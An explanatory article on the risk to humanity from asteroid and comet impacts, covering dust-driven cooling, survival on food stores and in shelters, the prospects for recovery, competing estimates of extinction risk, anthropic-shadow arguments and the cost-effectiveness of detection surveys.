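A newer climate simulation suggests that worldwide effects may begin at smaller sizes. Lan Dai and Axel Timmermann (2025) modelled the impact of an asteroid like Bennu, about 500 m wide, assuming it would put 100 to 400 million tonnes of dust into the atmosphere. In the worst case, the world cooled by about 4 °C, rainfall fell by 15%, and the ozone layer lost about a third of its ozone. Plant growth on land and in the sea fell by 20 to 30% at first. Plankton recovered within about six months and then grew more than usual in some regions, because the dust supplied iron.

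The result depends most on the amount of dust, which was an assumption put into the model. Four hundred million tonnes is more than five times Bennu's mass. An impact throws out much more rock than the asteroid brings, but only the finest part stays in the air for long, and nobody knows that share well. Dust at the lower end of the range would do much less harm. The simulation covers only climate and plant growth, so it gives no death toll.

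Whether a bad harvest kills a quarter of humanity depends on how people respond. About a third of the world's grain feeds animals. If farmers slaughtered most of their livestock and governments shared the grain, the world could lose 30% of a year's crops without mass starvation. But if governments banned exports and people hoarded food, far smaller losses could kill hundreds of millions in poor countries that import their food. Nugent and colleagues note that estimates of deaths from impacts often leave out how people would react. A quarter of humanity is a reasonable guess for the death toll from a body around 2 km wide, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

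### Would anyone survive an extinction-scale strike?

The fossil record supports the case for extinction, since no dinosaurs except birds survived the last strike of this size. People are vulnerable because they are large animals that need to eat every day. The heat from falling debris might kill nearly everyone outdoors within hours. Photosynthesis might then stop for up to 620 days, and the cold could ruin harvests for years afterwards. Survivors would compete for the remaining food, with few working governments, power grids or hospitals. A group that lived through the first winter could still die out from disease or violence.

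But people, unlike dinosaurs, store food. World grain stocks are roughly 900 million tonnes. A person can get enough energy from about 0.6 kg of grain a day, so the stocks hold about 1.5 trillion daily rations. That would feed 8 billion people for only six months, but it would feed 2.4 billion for 620 days or 800 million for five years. Even if fire, flooding and looting destroyed 99% of the grain, the rest could keep about 8 million people alive for five years.

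The calculation shows that there would be enough food for some people to survive, but not that they would get it. A few countries hold much of the grain, and billions of hungry people might eat most of it in the first months. Small groups with their own stores, far from large cities, would have the best chance.

People could also make some food without much sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), argue that mushrooms grown on dead wood, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas could replace farming for several years. Mushrooms need little equipment and dead trees would be plentiful, but mushrooms provide few calories. Making the sugar and protein requires working factories, which an extinction-scale strike might not leave. These methods therefore look more useful after a strike by a body 1 or 2 km wide than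 after one like Chicxulub.

Fishing would help at first, because fish in the open sea would outlive the plankton by weeks or months. The marine food chain would then probably collapse, as it did after Chicxulub. Rivers and lakes might do better for a while, as they did then.

### Islands, mines and shelters

People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, so a catastrophe has to be severe everywhere to kill everyone. The sea keeps islands and coasts from getting as cold as the middle of a continent. In one simulation of the Chicxulub dust, photosynthesis also recovered first in the southern summer, which would favour places like New Zealand. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have ranked island countries by how well they could feed themselves in a nuclear winter, with Australia and New Zealand near the top. But their worst case assumes 150 million tonnes of soot, less than half of what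 Kaiho and Oshima estimate for Chicxulub. An island that could keep farming through a nuclear winter might have no harvest after an extinction-scale strike and have to rely on stored food, like everywhere else.

Being underground would protect people from the heat. Some people are always in mines, tunnels and submarines, so even a strike without warning would leave some alive after the first day. The harder part is staying alive for the following years. Salotti (2023), in *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction*, sorts shelters into three categories:

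| Category | How people in it would live | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | On stored supplies, for two to three years | They must be able to farm outside as soon as the supplies run out |
| B | By growing food and making what they need | There are few reserves if something important breaks |
| C | Like B, but with three times the necessary capacity in every system | It may be impossible to design and build in time |

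To test whether a group is large enough to support itself, Salotti compares the work it must do with the time it has. Larger groups need less work per person because they can share. If ten people can manage with two hammers, each of them spends a fifth as much time making and repairing hammers as someone living alone. Salotti allows 2,740 hours of work per person per year, after subtracting sleep and the time of those who can't work. People in a category B shelter have to do all their farming, repairs, energy production, manufacturing and child care in those hours, while people in a category C shelter have to do it all in a third of that time, or about 910 hours.

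Salotti designed these shelters for an impact by a comet about 100 km wide, which would heat the whole surface above 100 °C and might keep people underground for decades. After an impact by a body 10 km wide, the surface should be bearable within days, and the main shortage would be food. The supplies in a category A shelter would outlast the 620 days of darkness in the most pessimistic dust model, but perhaps not the cold years that follow, so the shelter would need to store more. This would be quite practical, since five years of grain for 10,000 people weighs about 11,000 tonnes, less than one medium-sized cargo ship can carry.

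Warning time therefore helps more with survival than with deflection. The world grows about 3 billion tonnes of grain a year, and 8 billion people could live on about 1.8 billion. If people stopped using grain for animals and fuel, they could store about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. After two years, these savings and existing stocks would total 3.3 billion tonnes, enough to feed everyone for about 22 months. Ten years of saving would feed them for about seven years. In practice, people would save much less, because some grain would rot, meat would become scarce, and many governments would hesitate to impose such rationing before astronomers were sure of a hit. Still, two years' notice of a comet could save hundreds of millions of people or more, even though it would be nearly useless for deflecting the comet.

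Some people would probably survive a strike like Chicxulub, even without warning. About 8 billion people are spread across the world, so even a death rate of 99.9% would leave 8 million. The main reason for doubt is that the heat, darkness and cold would affect everywhere at once, so conditions that killed 99.9% of people might well kill the rest.

### Would civilization recover?

Eight million people is roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began. Their descendants built the modern world, but that took more than 10,000 years, with a fairly stable climate and a rich variety of plants and animals. Unlike the first farmers, survivors of an extinction-scale strike would have books, crop seeds, tools and huge amounts of refined metal. But many wild species would be gone, perhaps including insects that pollinate crops, and people have already used up most of the coal, oil and ore they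 can reach with simple tools.

A few thousand survivors might grow food and repair simple machines, but they would be too few to run the supply chains behind medicines, computer chips or fertilizer. They would lose many skills as specialists died without training successors. Mani and colleagues argue that risks from natural catastrophes have grown as societies have become more complex. A farming village in 1700 depended on few places beyond its own region, while a modern city can run short of food within days if transport stops.

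The same paper describes a more hopeful pattern in the fossil record, where groups of species that had already become resilient to earlier crises often did better in mass extinctions. It suggests that preparing for hurricanes, eruptions and large wildfires could likewise help societies survive much rarer disasters. The comparison is loose, because societies become resilient by planning rather than evolving. But food reserves, local power supplies and printed manuals would be useful in many disasters, so people have reasons to keep them whether or not a large asteroid or comet ever hits Earth.

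After a kilometre-scale strike, recovery looks very likely. Billions of people would probably survive, most cities and factories would still stand, and harvests would return within a few years. The danger is what governments might do in the meantime, such as fighting a nuclear war over food. Recovery after an extinction-scale strike is much harder to judge, because no global industrial society has ever collapsed. The survivors would have a very long time to rebuild, so a delay of a few thousand years would not by itself make the loss permanent. The loss would be permanent if the survivors later died out, or if industry turned out to need a resource they had lost.

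## How large is the risk to civilisation and to humanity this century?

The total risk from impacts is a sum over different kinds of objects. For each kind, researchers multiply the chance that one hits Earth in the next hundred years by the chance that the hit causes the outcome they are worried about:

risk = Σ (chance of impact × chance that the impact causes the outcome)

Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large impact fairly well. The chance that such an impact would cause civilisation to collapse or humanity to go extinct depends on what people would do afterwards, and it differs between the two outcomes.

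### How can a search lower the risk?

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide will hit Earth at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next hundred years. For asteroids at least 10 km wide, the chance is 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and 1 in 150 million in the next hundred years.

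The asteroids are on nearly the same orbits as before the surveys, but astronomers now know where most of them are going. Suppose 1,000 asteroids are equally likely to hit Earth and together make up the 1 in 6,000 chance, so that each contributes 1 in 6 million. When astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit and find that it will miss, its contribution drops to zero. Once they have ruled out 950, the remaining 50 leave a chance of 1 in 120,000.

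Before the search started, there was a chance of about 1 in 6,300 that it would find an asteroid on course to hit Earth, which would have raised the estimated risk to near certainty. The estimates that would follow from the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result was, average to the original 1 in 6,000.

Even a complete catalogue would not bring the estimate to zero, because the catalogue could be wrong. A simple way to allow for this is

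chance this century = long-run chance × (u + d)

where u is the share of asteroids that astronomers have not yet ruled out, and d is the chance that the surveys or the models behind them are so badly wrong that the long-run rate still applies. For asteroids over 1 km wide, u is about 5%, so a d of 1% makes little difference. For those over 10 km, u is close to zero, and the remaining 1% in Ord's figures is best understood as d. It is a judgement about how far to trust the surveys, not a count of missing asteroids.

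Ord's figure for asteroids 1 to 10 km across is still about right. *NEOMOD 2* estimates that 4 to 9% of these asteroids are still undiscovered, which puts the chance of an impact this century between 1 in 67,000 and 1 in 150,000. His figure for larger asteroids needs revising. It assumes a long-run chance of 1 in 1.5 million per century, or 6.7 impacts per billion years, which is close to the older rate that Nesvorný and Roig traced to errors. The newer rate of 2 to 4 impacts per billion years gives a long-run chance of 1 in 2.5 to 5 million per century. Multiplying this by the same 1% allowance for doubt gives a chance of 1 in 250 to 500 million this century.

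### What is the chance of a global catastrophe?

A strike by an asteroid just over 1 km wide would probably not kill a quarter of humanity, since the most likely threshold is 1.5 to 2 km. Salotti quotes a formula from a 2003 study for NASA that estimates how many near-Earth asteroids are wider than D km:

N = 1148 × D^(−2.354)

By this formula, 38% of the asteroids over 1 km wide are also over 1.5 km, and 20% are over 2 km. If the missing asteroids have the same mix of sizes, the chance of a strike above the threshold this century is between 1 in 310,000 and 1 in 610,000.

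Larger asteroids are easier to find, so the true chance may be lower still. But Chapman and Morrison thought the threshold could be as low as 0.6 km, and surveys have found a smaller share of asteroids that size. If the threshold is that low, the risk is several times higher.

### Are comets as dangerous as the remaining asteroids?

According to Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Ord suggests that comets are about as likely to cause a catastrophic impact as the remaining asteroids, with a chance of around 1 in 120,000 per century, or one impact every 12 million years. A long-period comet that passes inside Earth's orbit has a chance of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ of hitting Earth, so about 35 such comets over 1 km wide would have to pass each year to produce that impact rate.

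The actual number seems to be far lower. Counts of fairly large comets range from about one to three a year, which implies a chance of an impact between 1 in 4.2 million and 1 in 1.5 million per century. By these estimates, long-period comets add only 3 to 8% to the remaining risk from asteroids over 1 km wide.

Ord's claim is easier to support if it includes comets that return often. Centaurs are icy bodies that move among the giant planets, and Salotti cites a 2019 estimate that one over 1 km wide hits Earth every 14.4 million years. That is a chance of 1 in 144,000 per century, close to Ord's figure. But most of these bodies would circle the Sun many times before hitting Earth, which should give surveys time to find them. The long-run rate therefore overstates their danger this century, as it does for asteroids.

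Among the largest bodies, comets are probably more dangerous than asteroids. Siraj and Loeb estimated that a comet big enough to match Chicxulub hits Earth once every 3.8 to 11 billion years, a chance of between 1 in 38 million and 1 in 110 million per century. That is 2 to 13 times the remaining chance for asteroids over 10 km wide. Surveys can rule out such a comet only a few years ahead.

### From impacts to existential catastrophe

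Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million. That is 150 times higher than his estimate of the chance that an asteroid over 10 km wide hits Earth, but the two figures are consistent because the first also covers comets and smaller asteroids.

The 1 in a million estimate also covers smaller asteroids and comets, and it includes permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Ord puts the chance of an asteroid or comet over 1 km wide hitting Earth this century at about 1 in 60,000. If 6% of those strikes led to an existential catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 in a million. Asteroids over 10 km wide would account for less than 1% of that risk, even if every such strike ended humanity.

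The table repeats the calculation with the revised impact odds. The chances in the third column, 1% for a kilometre-scale strike and 20% for one like Chicxulub, are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

| Object | Chance of impact this century | Assumed chance of existential catastrophe after impact | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered asteroids, 1–10 km | 1 in 120,000 | 1% | 1 in 12 million |
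| Undiscovered asteroids, over 10 km | 1 in 250–500 million | 20% | 1 in 1.3–2.5 billion |
| Long-period comets, over 1 km | 1 in 4.2 million | 1% | 1 in 420 million |
| Long-period comets as powerful as Chicxulub | 1 in 38–110 million | 20% | 1 in 190–550 million |
| Total | | | About 1 in 11 million |

Nearly all of the total comes from the first row. Even if every strike like Chicxulub ended humanity, the total would rise only to about 1 in 9 or 10 million. But if 10% of kilometre-scale strikes led to a permanent collapse, the total would be about 1 in 1.2 million, close to Ord's figure. If only 0.1% did, it would be below 1 in 60 million.

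The result therefore depends mostly on a number that astronomers cannot measure. Since recovery from a kilometre-scale strike looks very likely, 10% seems too high. A figure of 1% or less is easier to defend, though still a judgement, and would make Ord's estimate about ten times too high.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, objects that even this range is surprisingly narrow. The objection is fair for asteroid impacts, because the odds of a kilometre-scale impact may well be right to within a factor of three, but the chance of a permanent collapse afterwards is known much less precisely.

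### Why is another published figure 1 in 300 million?

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, an article from The Conversation, compares Ord's 1 in a million with a much lower estimate. It credits Salotti with odds of about 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century.

Salotti thinks some people would find safe places after a 10 km asteroid hit the Earth, so he sets the threshold for human extinction at about 100 km. An asteroid that size, with a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre and a speed of 30 km/s, would have 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules of kinetic energy. That is over 1,700 times the energy of a typical 10 km asteroid, and enough to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 m of the oceans.

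The figure in the article probably comes from the lower of Salotti's two rates based on lunar craters, 0.03 impacts per billion years. Dividing by the 10 million centuries in a billion years gives 3 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 330 million. (Salotti's table gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the century, which is ten times too high.) This is a long-run average, and the chance in the next hundred years is much smaller because no near-Earth asteroid is anywhere near 100 km wide.

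Salotti considers long-period comets the greatest threat of this kind, because they would give so little warning. To estimate the chance, he first works out how many giant comets have orbits that cross Earth's:

0.33 × 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.157 × 4.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5

About 6.2 long-period comets over 1 km wide come within 3 au of the Sun each year, and a third of them are new arrivals. Salotti assumes that one in a billion is over 100 km wide and that 15.7% pass inside Earth's orbit. He then multiplies by the age of the solar system in years, which treats every giant comet that ever arrived as still orbiting the Sun.

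He then assumes that each one returns every 165,000 years, the period for a semi-major axis of 3,000 au:

1.5 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 / 165,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹²

The chance that a comet over 100 km wide will hit Earth is about 1 in 450 billion per century. The weakest input to this estimate is the share of comets that are that large. Salotti says the number of comets falls with the 3.5th power of their width, which would make the share one in 10 million, not one in a billion. The chance of an impact would then be 100 times higher, about 1 in 4.5 billion per century. A giant comet would also pass inside Earth's orbit about every 1,100 years, which a few centuries of telescope observations can't rule out.

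Salotti's and Ord's figures measure different risks. Salotti estimates the chance of an impact that would leave almost no refuge anywhere on Earth, while Ord also includes much smaller strikes that might lead to a permanent collapse. Most of the difference between their figures comes from these definitions, so it does not mean that they disagree about how often asteroids hit Earth.

The article's reason for preferring Salotti's estimate to Ord's is only partly fair. The reason given is that Salotti's is based on something like a count of past events, whereas Ord's is more subjective. But Ord's impact odds also come from counts, and he uses his judgement at the next step. Salotti's two crater rates are extrapolations that differ by a factor of 12.

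Both estimates are lower than those for some other threats. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a supervolcano is about 100 times as likely to cause a civilization-threatening catastrophe as asteroids and comets combined. The Conversation's article gives Ord's estimates for human-caused threats as 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for unaligned artificial intelligence.

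### What does humanity's survival so far show?

There is also a way to limit the risk without counting asteroids at all. If natural disasters were likely to wipe out humanity, they would probably have done so already. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this idea into a calculation. If the chance of extinction each year is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

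e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes (μ) were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be only one in a million. The first rate is therefore doubtful and the second almost impossible, and a longer record of survival would lower the upper limit on μ further.

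| Starting point | Years survived | Chance of extinction per century is probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

These limits cover all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. They are too loose to test the estimates for asteroids, since even the strictest is over 100 times higher than Ord's 1 in a million. But they rule out a large natural risk that scientists have overlooked, provided the risk was as great in the past as it is now.

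Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the limits against other evidence. Related human species typically lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The five great mass extinctions of the past 541 million years imply about a one-in-a-million chance per century of another from natural causes. Both figures correspond to rates below the limits for *Homo sapiens*. The team also compared the limits with older estimates of impact rates, such as one asteroid over 5 km wide every 6 million years. The newer estimate of one every 31 to 62 million years is even further below the limits.

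Our ancestors' survival is weak evidence of how deadly a kilometre-scale strike is. At 1.6 impacts per million years, about three asteroids over 1 km wide should have hit Earth since *Homo* appeared. Even if each had a 50% chance of killing all our ancestors, our lineage would still have had about a 20% chance of surviving until today.

The record is even less useful for judging the risk of collapse, because civilization did not exist for most of that time. Modern societies also have weaknesses that early humans did not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a government mistaking a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. But people now live in many more places and can store food, so extinction is probably less likely than it was for a small population in Africa.

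### Does our own existence bias the record?

One objection is that people could only find themselves on a planet where humanity had survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes past disasters look rarer or less severe than they were.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a huge disaster in the past million years, about 500 would have had one. If each of those planets had a 10% chance of still having observers afterwards, observers would remain on about 50 of them, as well as on the 500 planets that escaped. Only about 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, would have a disaster in their past. Observers who treated that 9% as the chance of a disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

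In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, however common the disaster is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide to disasters that nobody could survive. They call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

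Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could weaken their limits. They assumed that humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step has the same chance of happening every year, the bias is small. Even if the chance is extremely low, the strictest 200,000-year limit rises by a factor of only 1.2. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few species to reach science would be those that got there unusually fast, so they would look back on a short history.

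The limits fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years, all scientists would look back on at least that many years of survival, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an extinction chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the odds of surviving 200,000 years are about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Claiming that developing science early is even less likely than that would be very overconfident. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the timing of such steps can vary greatly.

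Thomas (2024) gives a more basic reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that, among planets whose inhabitants survived, the record shows fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, because safe planets are more likely to have survivors. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a reasonable guide. In the example of the 1,000 planets, the chance of a disaster was fixed at 50% from the start, so survival could not be evidence about it.

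A comment under Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, works through a simple case. Suppose the annual chance of a fatal eruption is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one year of survival, the probability that it is 1 in 2 falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 36%

The calculation would give the same answer if the event were a rainstorm that killed nobody. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the answer can shift slightly, to 38.5%, if there are two inhabited planets and people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. He doubts that this reasoning is sound.

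 The dispute matters little for asteroids, because the main evidence about them does not depend on human survival.

Impacts on the Moon do not kill anyone on Earth, so the lunar crater record does not depend on whether people survived to study it. Astronomers can also count the asteroids now in orbit, regardless of what hit Earth in the past. Ćirković and colleagues accept that telescope searches are now more important than craters for estimating the danger. In 2010 they did not think lunar craters could make up for impacts missing from Earth's record, because researchers could not date enough of the craters precisely and most of the large ones formed about 4 billion years ago. Mazrouei and colleagues have since dated many younger craters.

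Earth's own record shows about as many large impacts as asteroid counts predict. It should show fewer if the anthropic shadow had hidden many of them. For bodies about 1 km wide, the two agree closely. For those over 10 km, asteroid counts predict one or two impacts in the past 540 million years, and geologists know of one.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem in another way for disasters that would destroy all life. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had time to happen. Earth formed relatively late, and from this they calculate that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years, a chance below 1 in 10 million per century.

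### Was the search worth the money?

Newberry estimates how much the search for large asteroids cost for each life it could be expected to save:

cost per life = cost / (P × D × A)

For asteroids 1 to 10 km wide, Newberry puts the chance of an impact in the next century, as it looked before the search, at 1 in 5,000. Newberry assumes that an impact would kill an average of 1.9 billion people, a quarter of a population of 7.5 billion, and that finding the asteroid early would have a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. Multiplying these figures gives an average of 19,000 lives saved by the search. The search had cost about $600 million by 2021, or about $31,600 per life saved.

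The value of A is a placeholder. With decades of warning, people might have a much better chance of deflecting a 1 km asteroid or storing enough food. If A were 50%, the cost would fall to about $3,200 per life.

For asteroids over 10 km wide, Newberry assumes a 1% chance that a strike causes extinction, which would prevent 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity otherwise stayed on Earth. That gives $18,000 per life, or $30,000 to $60,000 with the revised impact rate.

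Newberry also makes two estimates of the value of finishing the search, assuming it costs $1.2 billion. Both omit the 1 in 20 chance of preventing the deaths, and the one for extinction also omits the 1% chance that a strike causes it. The estimates for the past search used these factors, so the last column of the table includes the missing ones.

| Search | Deaths counted | Newberry's cost per life | Cost per life with all factors |
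|---|---|---|---|
| Past | From strikes of 1–10 km | $31,600 | $31,600 |
| Past | From extinction | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Future | From strikes of 1–10 km | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Future | From extinction | $1,800 | $3.6 million |

Newberry notes that government programmes often value a life at around $9 million, while the most effective charities can save one for about $3,500. The past search was a bargain by the government standard, but probably not by the charity standard. Finishing it still looks worthwhile by the government standard. A search for long-period comets would be harder to justify, because they are more difficult to track and, at the kilometre scale, probably much less likely than asteroids to hit Earth.

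Jason Matheny estimated a far lower cost in his 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He considered a $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids for a century, and assumed that it would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), he counted the future as a population of 10 billion lasting another 1.6 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. The system would save 8 billion of those years on average, at $2.50 each.

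Over a 70-year life, that comes to $175, about a hundredth of Newberry's $18,000. Matheny's figure is lower even though his system costs 33 times as much as the past search, because he assumes that every strike of this size causes extinction, rather than 1 in 100, and that the system works half the time, rather than 1 time in 20. His risk estimate of one in a million also predates most of the survey results that have reduced the estimated risk.

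Both extinction estimates give people who may live in the distant future the same weight as those alive today. If only the present 8 billion people count, and a 10 km asteroid would kill them all, the past search for such asteroids cost about $2.3 million per life saved, and more searching for them would cost around $450 million per life saved. But the same $1.2 billion would also pay for finding smaller asteroids, which account for most of the remaining danger to people now alive.
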